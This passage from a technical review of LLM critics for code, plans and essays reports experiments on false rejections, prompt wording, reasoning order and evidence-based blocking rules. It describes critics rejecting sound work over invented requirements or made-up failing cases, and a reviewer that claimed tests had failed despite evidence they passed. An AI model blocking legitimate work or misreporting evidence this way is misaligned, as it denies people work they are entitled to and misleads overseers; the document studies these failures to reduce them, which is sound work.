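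More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the critic was instructed to ignore. In 28 cases, repairing the indentation produced an apparently correct program. Accepting one of these programs was consistent with the instructions but counted as a false acceptance.

Farrag left out programs whose labels conflicted with stronger tests or that the tests could not check, and added Java translations of HumanEval. On the 1,036 programs in this audited set, the false-rejection rate was 10.6% when the prompt asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when it also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when it asked for an explanation and a fix. Comparing each model's verdicts on the same program gives a rise of 5.4 percentage points from the first prompt to the third, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 6.7. Farrag had decided beforehand that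 a five-point rise would be large enough to matter in practice. The interval is entirely above zero but extends below five, so the effect is real but may be smaller than that.

Many of the remaining "correct" programs also turned out to be defective. One was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, although 6! (720) is not divisible by 7. Farrag examined every supposedly correct program that at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt, and looked for valid inputs on which it failed. This and related checks exposed 79 defective programs that had passed the audit. Many were Java translations with faults specific to Java, such as integer overflow. For 29 of 39 newly confirmed defects, at least one model that rejected the program had named the defect.

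With these corrections, the false rejection rate was only 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a critic had rejected. A defective program that every critic accepted would usually have stayed in the "correct" set and lowered the measured rate. People could also disagree about 29 programs that failed only at the limits of the numbers a computer can store. Counting those as correct gives rates of 5.0% and 8.7%.

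| Models and labels | False rejection: verdict only | False rejection: explanation and fix | False acceptance: verdict only | False acceptance: explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

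The first two rows use the same labels, so label errors can't explain the large difference between them. Farrag's models were newer, but the sampling settings and system prompt also differed, and the experiment did not separate their effects. In every row, asking for an explanation and a fix led to about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many false rejections. If that ratio holds more widely, the extra tasks will add fewer false rejections as critics improve. Results on the audited programs fit this pattern, with the false-rejection rate rising by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 points for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

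Farrag's critics caught almost no extra bugs under the longer prompt, but they gave developers useful fixes and explanations. When a critic correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews, or 85.1% on the tasks with the strongest tests. Model judges rated 99.5% of the explanations as identifying the defect. Nobody compared these ratings with those of human readers, although the judges did well on explanations that Farrag had deliberately made wrong.

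Suppose that 10 of 100 programs are buggy. Farrag estimates from the adjudicated labels that the critic catches 9.9 of them with either prompt. The longer prompt adds 2.0 false rejections and produces 9.2 repairs that pass the tests. It is worth using if the harm from one extra false rejection is less than the benefit of about 4.6 working repairs. With the audited labels, it adds 4.9 false rejections, and the break-even point falls to about 1.9 repairs. Proposed fixes can also break correct code, which would make the longer prompt less worthwhile.

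If a system uses only the verdict, the developer should ask only for a verdict, because also asking for an explanation and fix adds false rejections with no benefit. If the system needs all three, the developer could ask for the verdict first and request the explanation and fix in a second call only after a rejection. That should keep the request for a fix from influencing the verdict, but Farrag notes that nobody has tested it. All of these results come from short, self-contained functions, and a critic may behave differently on a large change to a real project.

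### Reasoning before the verdict

In Jin and Chen's prompts, the explanation came after the verdict, too late to change it. The standard prompt for the circuit benchmark also put the verdict first, followed by a short reason, but Mahmud tested the opposite order as well. Mahmud banned repairs, yet GPT-4.1 still rejected 59% of the correct designs. So a weak critic can be far too strict even when it isn't asked for a fix.

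Mahmud then varied two instructions separately for three models. The first determined whether the model gave its reason before or after its verdict. The second determined whether it had to trace the circuit's behavior step by step or could give a short reason. The table shows the share of correct designs that each model rejected.

| What the model wrote | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
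| Verdict, then short reason | 58.8% | 53.5% | 38.6% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 61.4% | 58.8% | 34.2% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33.3% | 23.7% | 27.2% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 19.3% | 18.4% | 15.8% |

Tracing the circuit helped a great deal when the models did it before giving a verdict, but hardly at all when they did it afterwards. A language model writes its answer in order, so its verdict can draw only on the reasoning that came before it. In one case, Gemma judged a design correct, then worked through the logic and concluded that the design was buggy. Mahmud found 15 such contradictions across the models, and the models got all 15 right when the reasoning came first.

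Tracing before the verdict made two of the three models miss more bugs. GPT-4.1's share of missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 2.6% to 14.0%, while Gemma's stayed at 3.5%. If 10 of 100 designs were buggy, the change would lead GPT-4.1 mini to make about 32 fewer false rejections and miss about one more bug. That is a good trade unless a missed bug is more than about 28 times as harmful as a false rejection.

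Models that already reasoned at length gained little from giving the reason first. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 97.4% of designs with either order, and gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse with the reason first. The change is therefore most useful for cheap critics that would otherwise answer immediately.

### Harsh personas and quotas

Jin and Chen's experiment and Farrag's replication show that asking a critic for an explanation and a fix can raise false rejection. In each experiment, every prompt gave the critic the same role, and none required it to find a defect. The results therefore don't show whether a critic over-rejects when a developer tells it to be ruthless or to find at least three problems.

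*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested personas on small models that judged answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. A "strict" persona had little effect on most of them. Qwen3-14B's accuracy went from 89.5% to 89.4%, and Phi-4's from 89.6% to 89.8%. These judges gave their verdicts in at most ten tokens, without room to reason.

Phi-4-mini was much more sensitive to the strict persona when it could reason at length. The persona lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, but by only 1.4 points when it had to answer immediately. Laddha and colleagues report that the persona made it second-guess correct answers. This complicates the advice to put reasoning before the verdict, because longer reasoning may lead a weak critic with a harsh persona to unfounded objections. A "lenient" persona could be similarly harmful. It lowered the accuracy of Llama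 3.1 8B's quick verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because the model began to accept wrong answers.

Laddha and colleagues reported accuracy but did not report false acceptances and false rejections separately, so a persona could have reduced the first and increased the second without much effect on their results. Their judges also saw the reference answer. A critic without one has to rely more on its own judgment, so a persona might influence it more.

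Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes a smaller comparison at the University of Idaho. Four models had explained how they classified the sentiment of 400 texts, and gpt-oss-120b scored the explanations on nine criteria, such as fluency and coherence. When Overton added three lines to the prompt instructing the judge to be harsh, the average score fell from 4.54 to 4.35 out of 5, and the scores became more spread out. Overton sees this as an improvement because the original scores were too generous to separate good work from mediocre.

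The quality of the explanations was not measured independently, so it is unclear whether the lower scores were more accurate. One result gives some reason to doubt that they were. Under the original prompt, gpt-oss-120b's own explanations had the second-highest average of the four models. Under the harsh prompt they had the lowest, almost entirely because their coherence score fell from 4.86 to 3.63. No other model's score fell nearly as much on any criterion. The comparison also understates what a harsh persona might do, because the "neutral" prompt already told the judge to be very critical. Both prompts told it not to find fault where there was none.

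The way a developer describes the task can have a similar effect to a persona. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether programs contained security vulnerabilities, keeping the code fixed and varying the text around it. For instance, a model asked to verify that code meets security standards may treat the review as a routine check, while one asked to identify threats may look for attacks. Alarming descriptions made the models flag more of the vulnerable programs, but also more of the safe ones, by nearly the same amount. The share of flagged programs that were vulnerable barely changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the vulnerability, so the alarming wording made them more suspicious but no better at finding faults.

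Shahriar and colleagues also found that verdicts depended on whether the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a junior developer, and on whether it included an earlier verdict. The direction of these effects varied between models, so a developer can't reliably correct for them, and it is simpler to leave such information out. BMad also recommends withholding the producer's reasoning, so that the reviewer judges the work itself and not the producer's intentions.

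There seems to be no controlled test of quotas. BMad's example compares two invented reviews, and *adversarial-review* contains no comparison. The closest precedent may be the forced critiques of Saunders and colleagues. Their separate scores for flaws suggest that a quota is less harmful when something other than the list of criticisms decides the verdict.

A test would give the same critic the same work with and without a quota, and include some work known to be free of defects. It would also have to check what the critic objected to, because a critic that rejects nearly everything will catch most defects by accident. Mahmud found that Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them. Without this check, a quota could appear to raise the catch rate when the critic had only invented faults in a defective program and missed the real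 one.

### Telling the critic what errors cost

A developer can tell the critic how bad each kind of error is and let it work out how strict to be. This works only if models act on that information. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models decided whether patients needed emergency care. The researchers told the models how bad it was to miss an emergency compared with sending someone to hospital needlessly, then used the models' decisions to infer the ratio they were actually applying. The inferred ratios rose and fell with the stated ones.

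*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) also tested models on yes-or-no decisions with unequal error costs, but found that models without special training failed even in this simple setting. The paper distinguishes two kinds of failure. A model may change its probability estimate when it learns the costs, although the costs have no bearing on what is true. Or it may keep its estimate and then choose the wrong action. A critic told that missed defects are terrible could therefore raise its estimate of how common defects are and also apply a stricter threshold, counting the same cost twice.

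Neither experiment involved reviewing another agent's work, so it isn't clear how well a critic would follow a stated ratio. Any stated ratio should at least be precise, because a range of 10 to 100 lets the critic choose between thresholds that differ by a factor of nine. It may be safer to ask the critic only for the probability of a defect and have ordinary code compare it with the threshold. The developer could then adjust the strictness without changing the prompt, and the critic couldn't misapply the ratio.

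This arrangement fails if the critic's probabilities are poor. In Mahmud's experiment, Gemma 4 reported complete confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts under the standard prompt, although about a fifth of its verdicts were wrong. If a program treated those figures as probabilities, it would assign nearly every design a 0% or 100% chance of being buggy, and changing the cost ratio would change almost none of its decisions.

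## Setting the grounds on which a critic may block

Debashish Ghosal, the developer of an open-source engine called PlannerCritic, told its critic to be adversarial. The critic then blocked plans for not being thorough enough, and wrongly escalated 16 goals over concerns about completeness. Four Signals' *I Told My LLM Critic to Be Adversarial* (2026) describes how Ghosal fixed this by adding rules to the prompt about which problems are severe and writing code that checks each blocking objection after the critic makes it.

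The code lets an objection block a plan only if it belongs to one of four families: unsafe sequencing, weak rollback (no good way to undo a step that goes wrong), unverified dependencies or feasibility. It downgrades any other blocking objection to a warning, whatever severity the critic gave it. In 92 runs after the repair, no advisory concern appeared as a blocker. The critic raised 132 blocking objections in those runs, all reportedly about real structural defects.

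The first result is weak evidence that the critic improved, because the code guarantees that result. A critic that made only trivial complaints would also end up with no advisory blockers, as long as it labeled the complaints honestly. The number of objections the code downgraded would be more useful. Many downgrades would mean Four Signals is right that the prompt alone was not enough, whereas hardly any would mean the new prompt had already solved the problem.

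The 132 objections are better evidence, but their value depends on who judged them and how, and Four Signals reports neither. The count also leaves out any real defects that the code turned into warnings.

Suppose a shop must move its orders to a new database without losing any order placed during the move. The plan is to copy the orders table, switch the shop to the new database, and then delete the old table. An order placed between the copy and the switch goes into the old table and is lost when that table is deleted. The critic blocks the plan if it files this defect under unsafe sequencing, but if it sees a missing step and files the defect under completeness, the code downgrades it and the shop loses orders. Because the code checks the label but not the content, the critic could also block the plan without naming a defect, by writing that the rollback section "could be more robust"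 and filing that under weak rollback.

Some developers don't let the model block anything. In *Deterministic First, LLM Second*, Longshore describes a check on submissions to a collection of Claude Code plugins. An earlier version ran Gemini on every submission and kept failing because of quota errors, timeouts and malformed output. In the new version, a program applies 12 fixed rules and gives one of three verdicts, and a language model only adds a five-line summary. The model can no longer cause a false rejection, but it also can't block a submission for a defect that the 12 rules don't cover, and catching such defects is often the reason for having a critic.

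### Why banning matters of taste is not enough

A list of permitted grounds is a natural response to vague complaints like those Ghosal's critic made, but it would still allow most false rejections in code review. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections from their experiment by the main reason the critic gave.

| Reason | What the critic did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | Claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without an example anyone could test | 48.2% |
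| Added requirement | Rejected the code for breaking a requirement that the task did not contain | 14.1% |
| Boundary error | Claimed a mistake at the edge of a range, such as < where the code needed ≤ | 13.2% |
| Misread specification | Misunderstood or overlooked part of the task | 11.7% |
| All others | Objected to style, speed or rounding, imagined crashes or unlikely inputs, or complained vaguely | 12.8% |

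Complaints about style, speed and rounding were only a small part of the last row. Even if a ban on vague objections and matters of taste had removed that whole row, 87% of the false rejections would have remained. In nearly half of the false rejections, the critic claimed a logic error, which any sensible list of grounds for blocking code has to include.

These shares are approximate. Farrag's later audit showed that some of the supposedly correct programs were defective, so some of these objections were right. Those valid objections probably cited logic or boundary errors, so the shares for those two categories may be too high. The data also repeated many problems, so objections to one program could count several times. The tasks had fairly exact requirements, and complaints about thoroughness may be more common when critics review plans, where it is less clear what a complete answer includes.

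Asking the critic to be specific does not solve the problem by itself. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asked for particular lines or behavior, yet it led to the most false rejections on average. Jin and Chen suggest that critics treat common mistakes as proven ones. For example, boundary mistakes are common in real code, so a critic that sees a boundary may report a mistake there without checking. Jin and Chen recommend that prompts separate a "possible risk" from a "confirmed violation", and that the critic cite the requirement the code breaks and give an input that produces the wrong output.

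### What a blocking objection has to contain

Jin and Chen's advice covers two parts of a good objection. A developer can also require the critic to state where the defect occurs and what harm it causes, and let the critic block only when its objection has all four parts. For the database plan, "not thorough enough" would become the following.

| Part | Objection to the plan |
|---|---|
| Requirement breached | The move must not lose any order placed while it is under way. |
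| Place | Between step 1 (copy) and step 2 (switch) |
| Failing case | The copy finishes at 12:00, a customer places an order at 12:05, and the shop switches at 12:10. |
| Consequence | Only the old table contains the order, and step 3 deletes it. |

The producer can now check the objection and knows what to fix. Someone who disagrees can also refute it, for instance by showing that the shop takes no orders between 12:00 and 12:10.

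Making critics quote the requirement they say a plan violates is meant to stop them from inventing requirements. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the task, and the quotation makes a misreading easier to see. Some requirements, such as not publishing customers' passwords, are so obvious that nobody writes them into each task. The developer therefore needs to give the critic a standing list of these to cite, or the critic could not block a plan that leaked passwords.

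Requiring a failing case addresses claims about logic and boundaries, which together make up 61% of the false rejections. To block the summing function, the critic that said its loop stopped one number short would have to write that N = 3 gives 3 instead of 6. Anyone could then run the function, get 6 and dismiss the objection. The critic may still invent a failing case, as GPT-4 did when it cited connections that weren't in the network it was coloring. But a false example is much easier to expose than a false statement that the logic is wrong.

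Requiring a consequence keeps trivial defects from blocking approval. The summing loop and the formula disagree only for negative numbers, so if the program never uses any, the critic should mention the difference and approve the function.

A critic doesn't also need to diagnose the cause. When Jin and Chen's critics correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the recorded symptom in 91–100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the type of bug in only 38–75%. The symptoms were easier to match because they were broad categories such as "incorrect output". One critic reviewed a digit-counting function whose loop stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. It wrongly blamed missing logic rather than the wrong value, but it correctly gave 12345 as an input that the function would miscount, which is enough to justify blocking the function.

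The form could also cause false rejections, because a model that has to fill in four boxes may invent something to put in them. The experiments on prompts showed that asking for explanations and fixes can raise false rejection. The developer should let the critic leave a box empty, and have code turn any incomplete objection into an advisory remark. The developer should probably also not ask for a separate verdict. The critic would only list its objections, and the code would block the work if at least one was complete. This prevents the critic from rejecting the work and then looking for a reason. Jin and Chen did not test a form like this, so its effect on either error is unknown.

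Two other objections to the database plan show the difference between blocking and advisory objections. "The plan should describe the copying in more detail" cites no requirement and no failing case, so it is advisory. "There is no way back if the new database is too slow" is harder to classify. It has a clear failing case, because the old table no longer exists, but it blocks only if the standing list requires changes to live data to be reversible. Otherwise, it goes to the person who set the task, who may add that requirement.

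Missing detail can be a serious defect when an agent will carry out the plan. Vankhede, in *The Plan Blocked Me. That Was the Correct Outcome*, points out that human engineers know what they left out of a plan, while an agent fills the gaps with its best guess. A critic should therefore block a plan over a gap if any reasonable guess would break a requirement. Suppose the plan tells an agent to delete "old" orders, and customers may return goods for two years. One agent might delete orders more than seven years old, and another might delete those more than one year old. The critic can give the second guess as its failing case, because it would delete orders that customers can still return.

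Ordinary code can find some gaps in a plan without a critic. GitLab's *Plan readiness scoring*, a design still in progress, lists possible signals such as whether a plan has acceptance criteria and whether it leaves decisions pending. These checks are consistent and take little compute, but a plan with every section filled in can still lose the shop's orders.

### How human reviewers limit blocking

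Organizations with human reviewers have had to solve much the same problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet standards. A committee of its area directors, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), reviews each document before publication, and a director can stop a document by entering a position called DISCUSS. The IESG issued criteria for using DISCUSS in 2014. Nottingham (2023) copied these criteria into *DISCUSS Criteria*, a proposal to give the IETF community control over them.

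Under these criteria, a director may block a document if its protocol won't work properly, would create serious security holes, or would damage the internet if widely used. Directors may comment on style, or on a missing reference that readers don't strictly need, but may not block over either. They also may not block because they prefer a different but equally sound design. The criteria also forbid an "IOU" DISCUSS, in which a director says "I think there's something wrong here" and promises to explain later. A critic who objects that work is "not thorough enough" is doing the same thing without promising an explanation.

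The IESG lets a director block a document for being vague or incomplete only when the flaw has a consequence, such as two companies following the document but building products that could not work together. BTW Media's *The IESG DISCUSS that can stop a standard* defends the blocking power on these grounds. The people who implement a standard may never speak to one another, so an ambiguity "becomes divergent code". Agents that follow the same plan separately have a similar problem.

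Other parts of the criteria would also suit AI critics. A director may not paste an outsider's review into a DISCUSS unless they understand and agree with it. Developers could apply the same rule to a critic that passes on another agent's objection. Directors also should not raise new issues about unchanged text that they have already reviewed, because the same person may find different issues on every reading. For an AI critic, this rule would help end the revision loop, but it should have an exception for defects that could cause serious harm and that the critic missed the first time.

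The IESG (2025) requires directors to post their reasons when they enter a DISCUSS. The group approves a document despite a DISCUSS if the document returns to a second meeting with only that one, no other director supports the DISCUSS, and the document otherwise has enough votes. A director who opposes a document but does not want to block it can enter "Abstain", which is closer to an advisory remark than to a critic's abstention.

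The IETF's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022) tells authors that a DISCUSS is a discussion, "not a death knell", and the criteria allow the discussion to end with no change to the document. A producer agent should also be able to answer an objection without changing its work, which makes a false objection less likely to turn sound work into defective work.

Two differences limit the comparison. The IESG describes its criteria as examples and lets directors block for other reasons, while Ghosal's code allows only four families. An open list is less risky for directors because they have to defend a DISCUSS to their colleagues. A critic agent has no reputation to lose, so the case for restricting it is stronger, but code that requires all four parts of an objection could restrict it without a closed list of subjects. The IESG also sees most documents only after a working group has reviewed them.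 A critic that reviews first drafts will usually see more defective work, so it should block on weaker evidence than a director would.

Under Google's main rule for code review, reviewers should favor approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if it isn't perfect (quoted in Willison, 2019). Reviewers therefore compare the change with the existing code, whereas an adversarial critic tends to compare it with an ideal version, which almost no change will match. But Slab's *Google Code Review*, which reproduces the guidance, also warns that codebases often get worse through many small declines, and it lets reviewers turn down a feature they don't want in their system. The rule also works less well for new work, since a plan to move a database may be better than no plan and still lose orders.

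In its book on engineering practices, Google tells reviewers to defer to the author's approach. They may propose an alternative if it would make the code easier to understand or improve how it works, but not because of personal opinion. Google still allows a change to be blocked over style. Someone trained in the programming language must confirm that the code follows agreed practices, because other engineers will have to read and maintain it. The IESG doesn't allow blocking on stylistic grounds at all. A developer can take a middle course by letting the critic block on style only when it can cite a written rule.

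The book also treats every question about what the code means as valid, since later readers will probably ask it too. The author may only need to explain the code more clearly. A question from an AI critic is weaker evidence of a problem, because the critic may have misread the task. Letting the critic ask still makes sense, as long as the producer can reply without rewriting anything.

Google's guide for reviewers recommends labeling comments by severity. "Nit" marks a minor point, "Optional" marks a suggestion, and "FYI" marks something to think about in future. Labels help human authors decide what to change, but they may not be enough for a producer agent, because models abandoned correct answers after the hypercritical judge's empty complaints. Downgrading an objection to a warning, as Ghosal's code does, may fail to protect sound work if the producer still reads the warning. A developer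 can avoid this by sending advisory remarks to a log or a person rather than to the producer.

### True concerns that are hard to prove

Rules like these will also exclude some correct objections. A race condition, for example, is a fault that appears only when two processes act in a particular order, so a program that has one may pass thousands of tests. Saunders and colleagues' work on summaries also suggested that models may detect flaws that they don't describe. A critic could therefore be right to suspect a program but unable to give a failing case.

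Mesos' *Effective Code Reviewing*, a guide for contributors to an open-source project, asks authors to assume that a reviewer has a real concern even if the reviewer can't explain it well. That assumption is much less safe with an AI critic. A human reviewer who struggles to explain a concern has usually noticed something, but a model can generate a paragraph of concerns about any piece of work.

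The cost of silencing true concerns can be compared with the benefit. Suppose a rule turns m false blocking objections and k true ones into advisory remarks, each about a different piece of work, and nobody acts on the remarks. With C_r and C_a again as the costs of a false rejection and a false acceptance, the rule is worth having if

m·C_r > k·C_a.

If a missed bug wastes nine hours and a false rejection wastes one, the rule saves time only if it downgrades more than nine false objections for every true one. A developer can estimate both counts by having a person check a sample of the downgraded objections. The same check would show whether Ghosal's four families are too narrow, but the developer also needs to confirm that the critic still blocks known-bad plans in each family.

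Some hard-to-prove concerns are easier to state if the failing case doesn't have to be a runnable test. For a race condition, the critic can describe a sequence of events, such as two processes both reading that one item is in stock and then both selling it. The producer can check whether anything in the code prevents that sequence.

For irreversible actions, the developer can require the producer to prove that the work is safe. A standing rule might require any plan to delete data to name a backup and show that somebody has successfully restored it. Without this evidence, the critic can block the plan without showing that the backup would fail. This fits the cost rule from earlier, because the harm would be so great that even a small chance of a defect justifies blocking. But the developer should demand such proof only for a short list of requirements. A critic that demands proof of everything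 will make the same mistake as the models that rejected sound restaurant recommendations because no review confirmed some requirement.

The critic may also have suspicions it can't support at all, and leaving these as warnings is risky too. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* describes a guard, meant to check code changes, that printed a message about its own failure and then let the change through. The post recommends a fail-closed rule and says to "spend false alarms like currency". The IESG similarly allows a director to hold up a document that has a working group's support if it could do significant damage, but this should be extremely rare.

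A developer could copy this by letting the critic raise a few unproven objections, perhaps one in every fifty reviews, with the limit enforced in code. Each objection would pause the work and go to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. The producer would see the objection only if the person agreed with it, and so would have no reason to "fix" something that might be sound. This takes some of the person's time and delays the work, so it suits tasks where missing a defect would do serious harm.

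### Essays and research plans

A critic can often give a concrete failing case even for essays and research plans, which have no test that can fail. The easiest kind to check is a contradiction. *Ask the LLM Where Your Plan Contradicts Itself* (Phoenix, 2026) describes a design for tracking links in social media posts. Phoenix kept adding features, such as QR codes and separate settings for each channel. Each change was reasonable, but the document still contained leftovers from earlier versions. A critic can quote two passages that can't both be true and explain what would go wrong if someone followed each of them. The author can then correct one or show that they apply to different situations.

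The failing case can be a source that contradicts a factual claim, or a result of a research plan that the researchers could not interpret. Suppose a team wants to know whether a critic reduces errors, and plans to compare this month's error rate with last month's, before it had the critic. If the team also switched to a better producer this month, either change could explain a lower error rate. A critic reviewing the plan can point to the comparison, describe that result, and explain that the team might keep paying for a critic that does not reduce errors.

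The objection "the sample is too small" can be equally concrete. Suppose the team hopes to detect a fall in errors from 10% to 8%, using 100 tasks without the critic and 100 with it. It would expect 10 errors without the critic and 8 with it, but chance alone typically moves the difference by about 4. The study would therefore be likely to miss the effect, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Without such a calculation, the objection is only advisory, because almost any study would be better with more data.

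Essays leave more room for taste, but the author's instructions can settle some disagreements. If the instructions say an essay is for beginners and it uses a technical term without defining it, the critic can cite the instruction, the sentence and the reader who would get lost. The objection "The opening is dull" may be just as true and matter more to the essay's success, but another good editor might disagree, so the critic should not block the essay over it.

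If a person is available, they can decide what to do with such remarks. In *Reviewing a strategy with an LLM*, the writer of a strategy document had a model criticize the draft, then ruled on each suggestion before the model revised it. The model suggested adding a four-week pilot phase, and the writer accepted but asked for only a short note about it. The model also suggested replacing some arbitrary measures of success, but the writer told it to delete them and not to suggest better ones.

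## Giving the critic evidence and testing its objections

A critic that has to give a failing case may invent one. A developer can guard against this by letting the critic check the work before it objects, or by testing each objection before it blocks anything. Both replace some of the critic's guesswork with observation, but a badly designed test can also reject sound work.

### Letting the critic run the work

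Most earlier attempts at automated code review gave the model only the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. A critic that sees only this may object that nothing checks for an empty list when a function in another file already does. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, whereas most changes to a critic's prompt reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The model gained repository access and the ability to run code at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more.

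OpenAI then trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for code review, including running the code and its tests. Experienced engineers rated its comments on recent changes to open-source projects and found fewer of them incorrect or unimportant. These ratings are better evidence than how often authors change their code after a comment.

Extra computing time also seems to help with over-rejection. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs even with little computing time, and that more time mostly reduced false alarms. A developer whose critic rejects too much could try giving it more time before softening its instructions. The test covered only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether the new objections a critic raises with more time are correct.

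Farrag tested a kind of evidence that is easier to produce on the six critics that reviewed short programs. Before each review, a script ran the program on the requirement's own examples. The prompt then listed what the program returned for each example, what it should have returned and whether the two matched. This lowered false rejection by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.7, and lowered false acceptance by half a point. With the corrected labels, false rejection fell by 0.4 points, and the interval included zero.

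The effect was probably small because the examples in a requirement tend to be ordinary inputs, while a critic often objects to how the code handles unusual ones. For instance, a correct result for N = 3 doesn't show whether the summing function handles negative numbers correctly.

Giving a critic permission to run code isn't enough either. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs with that permission. It rejected all 157 buggy programs, but also 26 of the 143 labeled correct, or 18%. It issued commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only that. It ran the program as submitted just once. A working rewrite doesn't show that the original fails. All 171 reviews ended in rejection, so the agent may usually have settled on a verdict before it ran anything.

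A developer should tell the critic to run the submitted program on the failing case and record the output before it writes a fix. Ordinary code can easily enforce this by checking a log of the critic's commands and downgrading the objection to an advisory remark if the critic never ran the submitted program.

### How well critics use decisive evidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked how well critics would do if given the results of a decisive test. GPT-5.4 had tried to fix real problems in Python projects, and each project's official tests, hidden from the model, determined whether it had succeeded. Many of the failures were hard to spot by reading. One patch was supposed to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false in a certain type of search. It rejected values "not in (True, False)", which looks right, but Python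 treats 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1.

Six models reviewed these attempts, and could accept, reject or answer "uncertain". They first saw organized but unchecked notes on the changed code, the requirements and what might be missing. Then they saw the results of the official tests. The table shows their error rates on 122 attempts, 90 of them defective and 32 sound.

| Critic | Catch rate with unchecked notes | False rejection with unchecked notes | Catch rate with test results | False rejection with test results |
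|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Llama did worse than chance when it had only the notes, rejecting a larger share of the sound attempts than of the defective ones. When given test results, five of the six critics rejected fewer sound attempts and more defective ones. Larger models were not consistently better, so a developer may gain more from better evidence than from a bigger critic.

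These critics were given the answer, though, because the same tests decided which attempts counted as sound. The experiment therefore shows that most critics can follow decisive evidence when they have it. Qwen 2.5 72B was an exception and still rejected nearly half of the sound attempts. Its prompt kept the unchecked warnings alongside the test results, which may have contributed to these rejections. On another set of sound patches, Llama sometimes claimed that the official tests had failed while citing evidence that they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting ordinary code act on a clear test result, so that no model has to interpret it.

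A developer rarely has official tests for new work, so Guo and colleagues also built a system that writes its own. It first rejects any submission that changes nothing or introduces an error a program can detect without running the code. Next, a model writes a test based on the reported problem, and the system runs it on the old code. The system keeps the test only if it fails because the requested behavior is missing, since a test that passes on the old code can't show whether the patch added anything. The system then runs the test on the patched code and accepts the patch if the test passes or rejects it if the test fails. Llama 3.1 8B reviews any submission that these steps leave undecided.

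This system caught 76% of defective attempts but rejected 66% of sound ones. The automatic steps settled only 36 of 121 attempts. Llama reviewed the other 85 and made 19 of the 21 false rejections. A better final reviewer might have helped, but the larger problem was that the system rarely produced a usable test.

The tests it did produce were weak evidence. When a patch failed its test, the rejection was right 82% of the time, but about 70% of all attempts that changed code were defective. When a patch passed, it was sound only 30% of the time, about the same rate as for all attempts that changed code. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support rejection but that one passing test can't establish that a patch is correct. Their figures come from only about 20 patches, so even a failure may be weaker evidence than 82% suggests, and it would be weaker still if the producer wrote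 fewer defective patches.

The system also has to distinguish a failed test from one that couldn't run. During development, an error unrelated to the patch led the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. A developer should record such an error as an abstention and repair the test.

### Testing the critic's own fix

If the critic supplies a fix with its rejection, a program can compare the fix with the original. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both versions on the task's tests and on extra inputs that another model generates from the requirement, then decides whether to keep the rejection. The last column of the table shows the filter's rules applied to the function that adds the numbers from 1 to N.

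| Result | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions pass and give the same outputs | Reverse the rejection | The fix only renames `res` to `total`. |
| The original passes and the fix fails | Reverse the rejection | The fix extends a correct loop and returns 10 for N = 3. |
| The original fails and the fix passes | Keep the rejection | The original really does stop one number short. |
| Both pass the tests but differ on an extra input | Keep the rejection | The fix uses the formula, which gives 3 for N = −3 where the loop gives 0. |
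| Both fail | Ask the critic again, up to twice, then keep the rejection if nothing changes | Both versions stop short. |

In the formula example, the filter's decision depends heavily on the extra inputs. If the task never allows negative numbers, the model should not generate −3, and the filter should reverse the rejection. If the model generates −3 anyway, the filter keeps a false rejection.

In Jin and Chen's own experiment, the filter cut average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but never by more than 2.5 percentage points. False rejection also fell sharply on MBPP, but that result is less reliable because the benchmark's tests never ran.

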